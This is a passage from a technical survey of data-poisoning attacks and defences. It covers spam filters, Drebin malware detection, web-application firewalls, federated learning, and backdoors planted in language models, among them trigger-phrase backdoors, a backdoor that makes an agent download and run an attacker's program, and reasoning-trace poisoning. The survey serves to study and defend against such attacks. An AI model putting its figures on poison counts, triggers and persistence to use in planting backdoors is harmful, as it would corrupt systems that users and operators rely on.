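The second defence adjusts the cut-offs between "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam" to fit the current data, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. With this defence, the filter stopped sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the total, so users would still have had to sort the spam themselves.

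### One person's filter and everyone's

Nelson and colleagues expected a personal filter to be about as vulnerable as a shared one. This is reasonable if vulnerability depends on the share of messages that are poisoned, but reaching the same share of a shared filter's data can take far more messages. One percent of a personal collection of 10,000 messages is about 100 emails, and the attacker only needs the victim's address. For the hypothetical service with 300 million benign items in memory, 1% is about three million. However, an attacker who poisons a shared filter can send the messages to his own accounts and still harm everyone who uses it.

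A shared filter gives much less protection against an attack on a few rare words. Under the SpamBayes formula, a word's score passes 0.5 once the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail. Suppose a service holds equal amounts of both, and a small company's name appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and no spam. About 1,000 spam messages containing the name will raise its score to a neutral 0.5, whether the service holds a million messages or a billion. The attacker still has to get those messages into the training data, though, and a large service is likely to notice them if they are nearly identical.

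These results are now mostly of historical interest. Even in 2008, some filters used learned word scores as only one part of their decision, and the known attacks on Gmail used false "not spam" reports instead of dictionaries. But the results showed that an outsider could do serious damage without seeing the training data, changing a label or knowing much beyond the victim's language.

### Limiting the attacker one step at a time

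SpamBayes was open source, so the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how much such knowledge is worth. Their name for the approach comes from four things an attacker may lack:

- Features: which measurements the model makes of each item, such as the permissions an app requests.
- Algorithm: how the model learns from them.
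- Instances: the examples in its training data.
- Leverage: the ability to change the features, as opposed to knowing them.

An outsider can't see the instances in a private stream. The operator may also keep features secret, and an outsider can't change some features even if he knows about them.

Their main test used a collection of 123,453 apps and Drebin, an Android malware detector with a linear model and 545,333 features. The attacker has a malicious app that he wants the detector to accept. He cannot choose labels, so he starts with a harmless app that resembles his own and adds about ten of the malicious app's features to it. The modified app is still harmless and should get a harmless label. He repeats this with other apps, testing their effect on his own copy of the detector, until the copy accepts the malicious app. Then he releases the modified apps and waits for the real detector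 to train on them.

Suciu and colleagues built 19,632 poisoned apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 built from apps that VirusTotal considered harmless, 89% kept that label, as an attacker would want.

They then ran 1,717 attacks under each of several limits, with at most 425 poisoned apps per attack, or 0.5% of the training set. An attacker with imperfect knowledge has to work from an imperfect copy of the detector, so an attack that succeeds on the copy can fail on the original.

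| Limit on the attacker | Success on his copy | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Doesn't know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Knows 10% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Knows none of it, but has 43,865 similar apps | 36% | 29% |
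| Knows none of it, but has 8,514 similar apps | 53% | 21% |
| Can change only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Keeping only the training data private therefore reduced the success rate from 50% to between 21% and 29%, provided the attacker could collect thousands of similar apps. This helps but is far from a complete defence. Hiding features worked much better. An attacker who knew only a fifth of them would have expected to succeed 79% of the time but succeeded 3% of the time.

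The attacker would eventually discover his mistake by submitting the malicious app and seeing whether the detector blocked it. But he would have to wait for the next retrain each time, so a long update cycle makes trial and error slow.

Outsiders usually face several of these limits at once, but Suciu and colleagues tested few combinations. When the attacker could change only 40% of the features and also knew only 10% of the training data, the success rate fell from 32% to 16%, and with 1% of the data it was 12%. An attacker who also had to guess the features would presumably do worse.

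Secrecy did much less to protect a neural network that classifies photographs. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% under every limit Suciu and colleagues tried, including when the attacker couldn't see two thirds of each image. One likely reason is that nearby pixels contain overlapping information, so an attacker can do without many of them. The test also favored the attacker, because it updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, at least four of them poisoned. In a large stream, an attacker would struggle to supply an eighth of every batch.

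Features an attacker cannot change can help protect a classifier, as experiments on two other systems show. One system predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and public databases of flaws. An attacker can post any number of tweets but cannot edit the databases, and the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attack on it succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many features, and 5% when he could influence few. A spam filter could do the same by combining the text of a message with the history of the sending server.

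RONI repaired none of the malware attacks on which Suciu and colleagues could run it, because each poisoned app does very little damage by itself. They also built a version that is told which app the detector misclassified and searches for training examples that could have caused the error, and this version repaired 15% of the attacks.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who faces several limits at once. The target is a malware classifier that retrains on new files chosen by a separate drift detector, which picks the files least like the classifier's past data. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and cannot choose labels. For Windows files, he can safely change only 17 of the 2,381 features. His poisoned files have to look unusual so that the drift detector selects them for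 training, but the malware he sends later has to look ordinary, or an analyst may inspect it. In some cases, an attack that worked against the classifier did not work well against the drift detector, so testing the classifier alone can overstate how vulnerable the whole system is.

### A quiet phase before the damage

The attacker at the other extreme can see the model as it learns. An operator who monitors accuracy would normally notice a steady decline and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to avoid such a visible decline. The attacker first spends a long phase preparing the model without noticeably reducing its accuracy, then makes the accuracy collapse with a single "trigger" batch.

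The attack exploits the way one update affects everything else the model has learned. When a model takes a small gradient step on a batch, its error on other data changes by approximately

−η × (gradient of the error on the other data · gradient of the error on the batch)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is large and positive if they point in similar directions. They normally do, so what the model learns from one batch also reduces its error elsewhere. During the quiet phase, the attacker alters each batch so that the model stays accurate but moves towards weights at which the gradient for the trigger batch points the other way. Learning from the trigger batch then increases the error on everything else, and this can happen even if the trigger batch itself is clean.

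Pang and colleagues first trained an image classifier normally for 20,000 steps. After 1,000 quiet steps its accuracy was 82.09%, and one step on a clean trigger batch then reduced it to 27.66%. By comparison, a single poisoned batch without a quiet phase reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The collapse to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker rewrites the updates that devices send to the server. An attacker who can only supply training data has much less power. In the simulations of ordinary online learning, where the attacker made small changes to the images, the trigger batch reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points at most. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The quiet phase still helped, since a poisoned batch without it reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

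Even these smaller effects require unusual access. The attacker sees the model's current weights at every step, calculates how to alter the next batch before the model trains on it, and knows which batch will be the trigger. In some of the stronger runs, the attacker also changes a setting of the training algorithm. A participant in federated learning routinely receives the current model, but somebody sending email to a private filter has none of this access. The attack also works only if the model is in use while it learns. An operator who freezes the model between retrains and tests each new version before release would notice a collapse of this size and keep the old version in service.

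Other attacks need less access. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) presents an attack on models that learn a series of tasks without storing old examples. The attacker can access the data for only one task and never sees the trained model.

Fitting poison closely to the current model also makes the poison easier to detect. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave each incoming image to the current model and to an older saved one, then measured how much the outputs differed. The difference was larger for poisoned images because the attacker had designed them for the current weights, and it grew when the saved model was older. The current model's outputs alone hardly separated poisoned images from clean ones. The method is practical for an operator who keeps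 old versions, but it should be less useful against an attacker who never saw the current model and so could not fit the poison to it.

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (2019), also used models that learn at different speeds, combining a fast learner, which adapts to real changes, with a slow one, which a short attack barely affects. They used a small set of clean examples to set each learner's weight. In a test on handwritten digits with 17% poisoned data, the fast learner's weight fell from 92% to 8% during the attack and returned to 92% once that learner had recovered. The clean set is the method's weakness because it either goes out of date or is open to poisoning, like the class averages in Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's filters.

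They also tried rejecting any example with a label to which the model assigned a very low probability. This completely stopped an attack that had raised the rate of confusion between sixes and nines from 12% to 25%. In a security stream, though, an unlikely label may be the first sign of a new kind of spam, and this defense would reject it.

### Limiting the attack by time

Most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that an attacker who can create more accounts can often get past such a limit. He cannot send a message last month, however. If the operator records when each item arrived, the attacker's only way to get old poison into the data is to have started early. They therefore measure an attack by two lengths of time:

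- earliness = last period of data collection − period of the first poisoned item + 1
- duration = period of the last poisoned item − period of the first + 1

For example, if the operator collects data until the end of July and an attacker sends poison from March to May, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three.

Their defence is temporal aggregation. In each period, the operator trains one new model on recent data only, and the latest few models vote on every item. An attack that began three periods ago can only have affected the three newest models, however many poisoned examples it used.

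Suppose nine models vote, each trained on data from one period. Eight choose the right label, and the oldest chooses a wrong one. In the worst case, an attacker makes every model he can poison choose that same wrong label.

| Attack began at most | Models it could affect | Worst possible vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period ago | 1 | 7 to 2 for the right label |
| 2 periods ago | 2 | 6 to 3 for the right label |
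| 3 periods ago | 3 | 5 to 4 for the right label |
| 4 periods ago | 4 | 5 to 4 for the wrong label |

The answer is therefore guaranteed against attacks that began up to three periods ago. If the dissenter had been the newest model, the guarantee would cover four periods, because the attacker would gain nothing by corrupting a model that was already wrong. The operator can calculate this for each item from the votes alone, without knowing whether an attack has occurred.

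Protection against attacks of limited duration also depends on how much data the models share. With one period per model, the vote above withstands any attack lasting up to three periods, even one that ended some time ago. If each model trained on three periods, one poisoned period would affect three models, and the guarantee would cover only attacks lasting one period.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines covering 71 months, where the task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They trained a new model every month and tested on the last 35 months, always using models trained on earlier data. With 24 monthly models voting, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

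They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but accuracy was low to begin with. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly, and the guarantees are useful only where the vote is correct. The headlines also suited a defence that splits the data by month. Training on the latest 12 months gave a slightly lower accuracy of 53.15%, so restricting each model to one month did not reduce overall accuracy. It did reduce accuracy in categories that change slowly. For travel headlines, accuracy was 52.30% with one month of data and 62.26% with twelve.

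For a spam filter, the bigger drawback is delay. If the older models all accept a new kind of spam, the vote will keep accepting it until newer models outnumber them. That takes five periods with nine models and about a year with 24 monthly models, which is too slow for spammers who change tactics daily. Daily models would adapt in days, but then the guarantee would cover only attacks that began within the last few days.

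The guarantee also doesn't cover the persistent attacker in Hu and Duan's impossibility result, who started long enough ago to have reached most of the voting models. Temporal aggregation makes this attacker wait and keep sending poison, which takes more effort and gives the operator more time to notice.

### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

Honest data can outweigh the poison when a system uses averages or votes, but some systems learn rules that lack this protection. A web application firewall blocks website requests that look like attacks. It can learn what normal input looks like in each form field and block everything else. For instance, if nobody types a quotation mark into the username field, the firewall can block quotation marks there and so stop many attacks on the underlying database.

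*WAPP* (2026) tested how safely a firewall can learn such rules from live traffic. It assumed that some attacks had already passed the existing firewall and so reached the learning system as successful, normal requests. One test used 990 honest requests to the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website, with ten attack strings to try afterwards.

Without poison, the learned rule blocked all ten attacks. When 0.2% of the training traffic was malicious (about two requests), it let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5% (about five requests) it let through half, and at 1% (about ten requests) it let through all ten. So few requests are enough because the rule records which characters appear in the field, and once it accepts a character, further honest requests without that character don't remove it. For a comment field, the rule let through three of the ten attacks even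 without poison, because honest comments contain much of the same punctuation as the attacks.

The team then added a "trust filter" that combines seven checks. Among other things, it discards requests that the existing firewall flagged, and it requires at least 50 internet addresses, 50 requests and 12 hours of traffic before it learns a rule. The most important check allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field.

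They tested the filter on another practice application with 1,080 clean and 116 malicious training requests. Without the filter, the learned rules let through 35% of attacks, and 73% of the rules accepted at least one. With all seven checks, these figures fell to 9% and 11%. The team's combined score for resistance to poisoning rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests. Without the 90% rule, the score would have been 77%. A cap on the number of requests from each address did not help in these tests, and the team leaves it off by default.

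An attacker who knew about the checks on addresses and time could satisfy them by spreading his requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours. He still failed, because the character he wanted the rule to accept never appeared in more than half of the values. If 990 honest values don't contain a character, he would need to send 8,910 that do for it to appear in 90% of all values. That is far more than two to ten requests, although somebody with a botnet could send that many to a quiet website without much trouble.

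With the defence's default settings, the firewall stopped all the test attacks at every level of poisoning up to 10%, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment. Legitimate users do type commas, full stops and hyphens, but in fewer than 90% of their inputs. For example, the firewall rejected the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because of its comma and exclamation mark.

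Lowering the threshold from 90% to 10% solved the problem for usernames. In a separate test with a more varied set of names, the change cut the number of legitimate names blocked from 28 of 43 to zero, and the rule still blocked all 13 attacks. But the team ran that test without poison. At a threshold of 10%, the attacker would need only 110 malicious requests alongside the 990 honest ones, instead of the 8,910 needed at 90%.

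## Experiments on whether the share or the number of malicious examples matters

The attack on the firewall depended on the number of malicious requests, since about ten were enough to defeat its learned rule. Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector was sensitive to the share of malicious examples instead, which had to reach at least 5.5%. Against a service with hundreds of millions of items in memory, an attacker may need to send only a few hundred messages if the number matters, but millions if the share does.

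### Why a larger stream was expected to help

Researchers who poisoned language models used to describe an attack by the share of the training data that was malicious, such as 0.1%. If that share determines whether an attack succeeds, an attacker would need ten times as many malicious examples to poison a model trained on ten times as much data, and the models with the most data would be the safest.

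Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, gave this idea a precise form. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the number of clean examples that the most efficient learning method needs to classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that, up to a constant factor, no defence can tolerate more than

N / n

poisoned examples. If n is 1,000, the limit is about 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, or 300,000 in 300 million. The reasoning is that once one example in n is malicious, any n examples the method learns from will include about one malicious example on average. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the rule for several simplified problems, with an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can delete examples as well as add them.

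The rule covers one input at a time. Averaging over all inputs extends it to indiscriminate attacks, but *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that this may overstate the attacker's power, because the attacker must mislead the model on many inputs with a single set of poisoned examples.

One of the proven cases suggests an exception. Suppose there are m possible inputs, each with its own label, and knowing one label doesn't help the model predict the others. The model has to be trained on an input before it can classify it, so n is roughly m and the limit is N/m, which is the average number of times each input appears in the training data. An attacker who wants to change one answer only has to match the number of clean copies of that input, however large the rest of the dataset is.

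### 250 documents at every size

The largest test of the older assumption is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

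They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each began like an ordinary document, then contained a trigger phrase followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

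The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 malicious documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the malicious share was more than 20 times smaller.

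Model size and data grew together in most of these runs, so bigger models might have learned faster from each poisoned document, offsetting the dilution. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely, since they changed the amount of clean text but not the model size. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, gave a stronger test. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

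They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The learning rate mattered far more than the dataset's size. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the learning rate 16-fold.

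How the attacker spreads the poisoned examples also matters. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied how often a poisoned batch arrived and how much of it was poisoned. The gap between poisoned batches made little difference, but the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they were packed into a few batches. This is probably because the model takes one step per batch, so a hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce only one step towards the backdoor. In the fine-tuning tests, examples spread evenly through the data worked best. An outsider who sends a few messages a day would naturally produce this even spread.

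### How clean data can help the attacker

These were all language models, which generate text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) included a small image classifier, which is closer to a spam filter. They took a network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

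Afterwards, adding the patch to a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 almost always made the network classify it as a 7. Adding it to the other digits, which the attacker had never poisoned, worked only 9.8% of the time. The researchers then added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch. This lowered the share of poisoned images but raised the attack's success on the unpoisoned digits to 60.5%.

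In the poisoned images, the patch and the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so the network cannot tell which of them explains the label 7. The clean images rule out the shapes and leave the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model in which the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k)]

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 clean examples. As the amount of clean data grows without limit, the last term disappears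 and the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

The clean examples have to be of the same kind as the poisoned ones. In the digit test, adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the success rate to 6.2%. An attacker on a mail service doesn't have to supply suitable clean examples, because honest users send plenty of ordinary mail without the trigger. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one language-model test with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor appeared only when there were about 500 or more poisoned ones.

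### Which clean examples protect a model

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) helps explain when dilution works. It studies the general loss of quality on clean data, not backdoors, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has many weights to learn, and each training example carries information about only one of them. A share ε of the examples is malicious.

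Suppose there are five examples per weight and the share of malicious examples, ε, is 1%. About 5% of the weights receive a malicious example, and these weights end up badly wrong because they have too few clean examples to outweigh it. The other 95% are unaffected, so total damage is proportional to ε. Now suppose there are a million examples per weight. Every weight receives about 10,000 malicious examples and 990,000 clean ones, so the poison moves each weight about 1% as far as malicious examples alone would. Damage depends on the square of this movement, so it is proportional to ε².

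The full calculation adds a cap on the influence of extreme examples. A low cap restrains the poison but throws away information from rare clean examples, so the best cap depends on ε. With the best cap, the damage grows as

- ε^(q/(q + 2)) when each weight has few examples
- ε^(2 − 2/q) when each weight has many

where q now measures how quickly extreme clean examples become rare. For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the malicious share to a hundredth then cuts the damage to a tenth if data is scarce and to a hundredth if it is plentiful. Simulations matched both predictions. Halder and colleagues also found that damage to real language models followed a power of ε, but their explanation of that result rests on further assumptions about how such models train.

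They express everything as a share, but the mechanism suggests when the count should matter instead. If each weight has few examples, ten malicious examples spoil up to ten weights, however many other weights and examples there are. If each weight has many, the clean examples outweigh those ten. So only clean data about what the attacker wants to change protects the model. If k clean examples and m malicious ones bear on it, the share that matters is m/(m + k), not the malicious share of the whole stream.

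The table applies this to a service with 300 million benign items in memory, and then to one ten times larger.

| What the attack relies on | Clean examples with it, 300 million items | Clean examples with it, 3 billion items |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase nobody else uses | 0 | 0 |
| A phrase in 1 message in 10 million | 30 | 300 |
| A phrase in 1 message in 100 | 3 million | 30 million |

The attacker can use the unknown phrase as a trigger with just enough examples for the model to learn it, and that number stays the same as the service grows. To change how the filter treats the common phrase, he has to compete with millions of legitimate messages, and with ten times as many after the service grows. Moving the boundary between spam and ordinary mail is harder still, because every benign example helps keep it in place.

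Measurements on other models are consistent with this. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) fed 20,000 ordinary photographs to backdoored image models and found that the internal features behind conventional backdoors hardly responded to them. Training on clean data of this kind therefore does little to correct those features. Attacks without a trigger need much more poisoned data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained language models further on text containing false facts. The models gave the false answer more often as the poisoned share rose, but it passed 55% of answers at every model size only when 90% to 100% of the text was poisoned.

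*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), an apparent counterexample, found that DNA models learned backdoors only after poison reached roughly 0.5% to 1% of the training data. The experiment steadily increased the poison during a single run, so the number and share of malicious examples rose together, and the result doesn't show which mattered.

A trigger doesn't have to look strange. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to carry out tasks on a computer and planted a backdoor that made them issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, a file path containing a company's name triggered the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. A string of rare characters did so for only 10.5%, although the two sets of prompts differed. A spammer might similarly use an ordinary-looking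 footer, if few legitimate messages contain it.

### How long a backdoor lasts

In a filter that keeps updating its old weights, as Stalwart's does, a planted backdoor lasts until later training removes it, which can be slow. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the success rate of the language-switching backdoor declined gradually. In one test it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further drop took longer than the one before. In Llama, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come first.

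The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) seems to be more durable. The researchers poisoned ten of the 1,000 worked solutions in a dataset for teaching models to reason. They kept the questions and final answers correct but added text to the reasoning, such as a recommendation for a fictional chemistry textbook. A model trained on the dataset then recommended the book to users who asked for study materials. When the researchers continued fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 80%.

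However, the clean set was only as large as the poisoned one, and Souly and colleagues needed far more data to remove their backdoor. The success rate was also measured on only 100 test questions, so a one-point change means little. Training a smaller model on 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical solutions did reduce the attack's success rate, from 60% to 51%, but it also cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 63.8% to 51.2%.

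A backdoor in a robot-control model faded at a similar pace. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the backdoor's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 training steps on clean data and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot also became slightly worse at its normal tasks, which may account for part of the decline.

The content of the clean data seems to matter more than its amount. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, which contradicted the planted behavior of answering in German. About 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success to below 30%. Hu and colleagues' ordinary training on computer tasks never contradicted their planted rule, and the file-path backdoor was as strong at the end of that training (92.7%) as near the beginning (92.0%).

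Reusing old clean data can preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested triggers designed to survive later training. Fine-tuning on different tasks reduced one backdoor's success rate to 67%, but also made the model worse at its original task. Mixing in clean examples of that task restored much of the lost accuracy and returned the backdoor's success rate to 100%. An operator who retrains a filter on old mail to maintain its accuracy could preserve a backdoor in the same way.

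A spam filter has an advantage over these models because some recipients will report the spam when the attacker uses the trigger. Each report is a clean example that contains the trigger and contradicts the backdoor. If the filter learns from those reports, a backdoor that could have survived years of ordinary mail may not survive many update cycles of heavy use. An attacker who needs the backdoor for only one important message avoids this problem.

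### From language models to a private stream

The attackers in Souly and colleagues' experiments write whole training examples, including the behaviour the model should learn. That assumption is reasonable for web text, where the next words serve as the label. An attacker who sends mail to a private filter doesn't choose the mail's label. He could send harmless newsletters with an odd phrase in the footer and hope that they count as legitimate. But under Stalwart's rules, a message that nobody reports or replies to usually creates no training example, so he would need correspondents or accounts of his own. (False feedback is another route, with its own drawbacks.) The filter would also have to record the phrase as a feature, which an outsider cannot check directly.

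The number 250 also doesn't apply to other settings, because it comes from experiments with one kind of backdoor and documents averaging 1,680 tokens, far longer than most emails. The GPT-3.5-turbo attack needed 50 to 90 examples, and Chaudhari and colleagues used ten. None of these experiments poisoned a large commercial spam filter, so the number needed for one is unknown. The safer conclusion is that this number may stay roughly constant as the stream grows.

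Even then, the examples have to reach the training set. Suppose an attack needs 250 training examples and the operator trains on a random 1% of submissions. The attacker must then send

250 / 0.01 = 25,000

submissions on average. Because the selection is random, 25,000 gives him only about an even chance of landing at least 250, and he needs about 27,700 for a 95% chance. Sampling still does nothing against an attack that depends on the share, as this comparison for the service with 300 million benign items shows:

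| What the attack needs | No sampling | 1 in 100 sampled | 1 in 1,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 training examples | 250 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 1% of the training data | 3.03 million | 3.03 million | 3.03 million |

Random sampling is therefore a defence against backdoors with rare triggers, and its only drawback is that the operator trains on less data. It stops working as a defence if the operator favours unusual items, as a drift detector does, because a message with a strange phrase may then be more likely to be selected than ordinary mail.

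Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this kind of loss for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, simulated adding poisoned comments to them, and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would get a poisoned comment into the training data, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones through. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would have to post about 6,300 comments.

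Private services don't publish their selection rates, so an outsider can't calculate in advance how many accounts and submissions he needs. At a rate of 1%, with a 30-day window and a cap of ten submissions per account over the window, he would need about 2,500 accounts and 830 submissions a day. Supplying 1% of the data would take 303,000 accounts. He doesn't have to know the rate, because he can keep submitting and test the trigger on his own account after each update.

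## Simulations of training on users' own devices

A mail provider already stores its users' messages, so it can train a filter on them in one place. A keyboard app would have to collect everything people type to do the same. Google instead trains the next-word predictions in its Gboard keyboard with federated learning, which keeps the typed text on the phones. The data from such systems is proprietary, so researchers who study attacks on them usually simulate the training by splitting a public dataset among imaginary devices.

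### One round of training

1. The server picks a small random group of devices and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data.
3. The device subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends the server the difference, which is its update.
4. The server averages the n updates it receives and changes the model accordingly:

new model = old model + η × (sum of the updates) / n

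Each round of training uses a different group of devices. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) suggest that a realistic system for training on phones has at least 10 million devices and picks 100 to 1,000 of them per round.

An attacker can poison the data at step 2, for example by typing misleading text, and let the app compute the update as usual. Or he can send a false update at step 3, which researchers call model poisoning. Model poisoning is more powerful because some updates cannot come from any data. For instance, if part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, the gradient of that part is always 0 or 1, but an attacker who writes the update himself can enter 500.

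The attacker can also cancel out the averaging. Suppose 50 devices take part in a round, η is 1 and the honest updates are small because the model has nearly finished learning. To move the model by a certain amount, he sends an update 50 times that size. The server divides it by 50, so the model moves by roughly the amount he wanted.

In federated learning, the attacker can't see other people's data, and the server can't see his. A device he controls does receive the current model whenever the server picks that device. An operator who suspects a spam message can open it, but as *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out, a federated learning server has no easy way to verify which updates are genuine. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the total of all the updates, which makes false updates even harder to counter.

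### 250 million phones

Research on indiscriminate attacks used to assume that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices in leading papers on attacks, and up to 50% in papers on defences. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calculates that for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

They then asked which attackers are realistic. An attacker can alter either data or updates, he may or may not see the model, and he either adapts his attack during training or prepares it once. That gives eight combinations, and they reject six:

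- Two have him rewriting updates without seeing the model. But to rewrite updates he must have broken into the device, where he can see the model.
- Three have him seeing the model but using a weaker attack than he could. Seeing it also requires breaking in, and then he may as well rewrite the updates and adapt them each time.
- One has him adapting poisoned data without seeing the model, so he has nothing to adapt to.

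This leaves an attacker who prepares bad data once, without seeing the model, and an attacker who has broken into devices and sends a new false update whenever the server picks one of them. The last rejection is the least convincing for a model that never stops learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the copy in training is separate from the copy that makes predictions on the phone. But the operator eventually releases the trained copy, and the attacker can then test it and change the bad data.

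They estimate that an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of devices and send false updates from at most about 0.01%. Among a billion phones, that would still be a million phones with poisoned data and 100,000 sending false updates. Buying 100,000 phones at their figure of $25 each would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to unlock the phones, avoid Android's abuse checks and keep the attack code working as the app changed. They argue that a team that could do all this would make more money from stealing passwords or from bank fraud.

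The simulations used datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). The server picked 50 devices per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two, and simply averaged their updates.

| Dataset | Devices | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
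| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, contrary to earlier claims that a single malicious device could stop a model from learning. The table supports this conclusion for poisoned data, but it is generous for false updates, where the fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% means 60% more errors.

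The figures are also rough. Elsewhere the paper gives the FEMNIST losses as about 2 points for false updates and 5 for poisoned data, which reverses the order in the table. The last CIFAR10 figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of attackers, since 0.01% of 1,000 devices is a tenth of a device.

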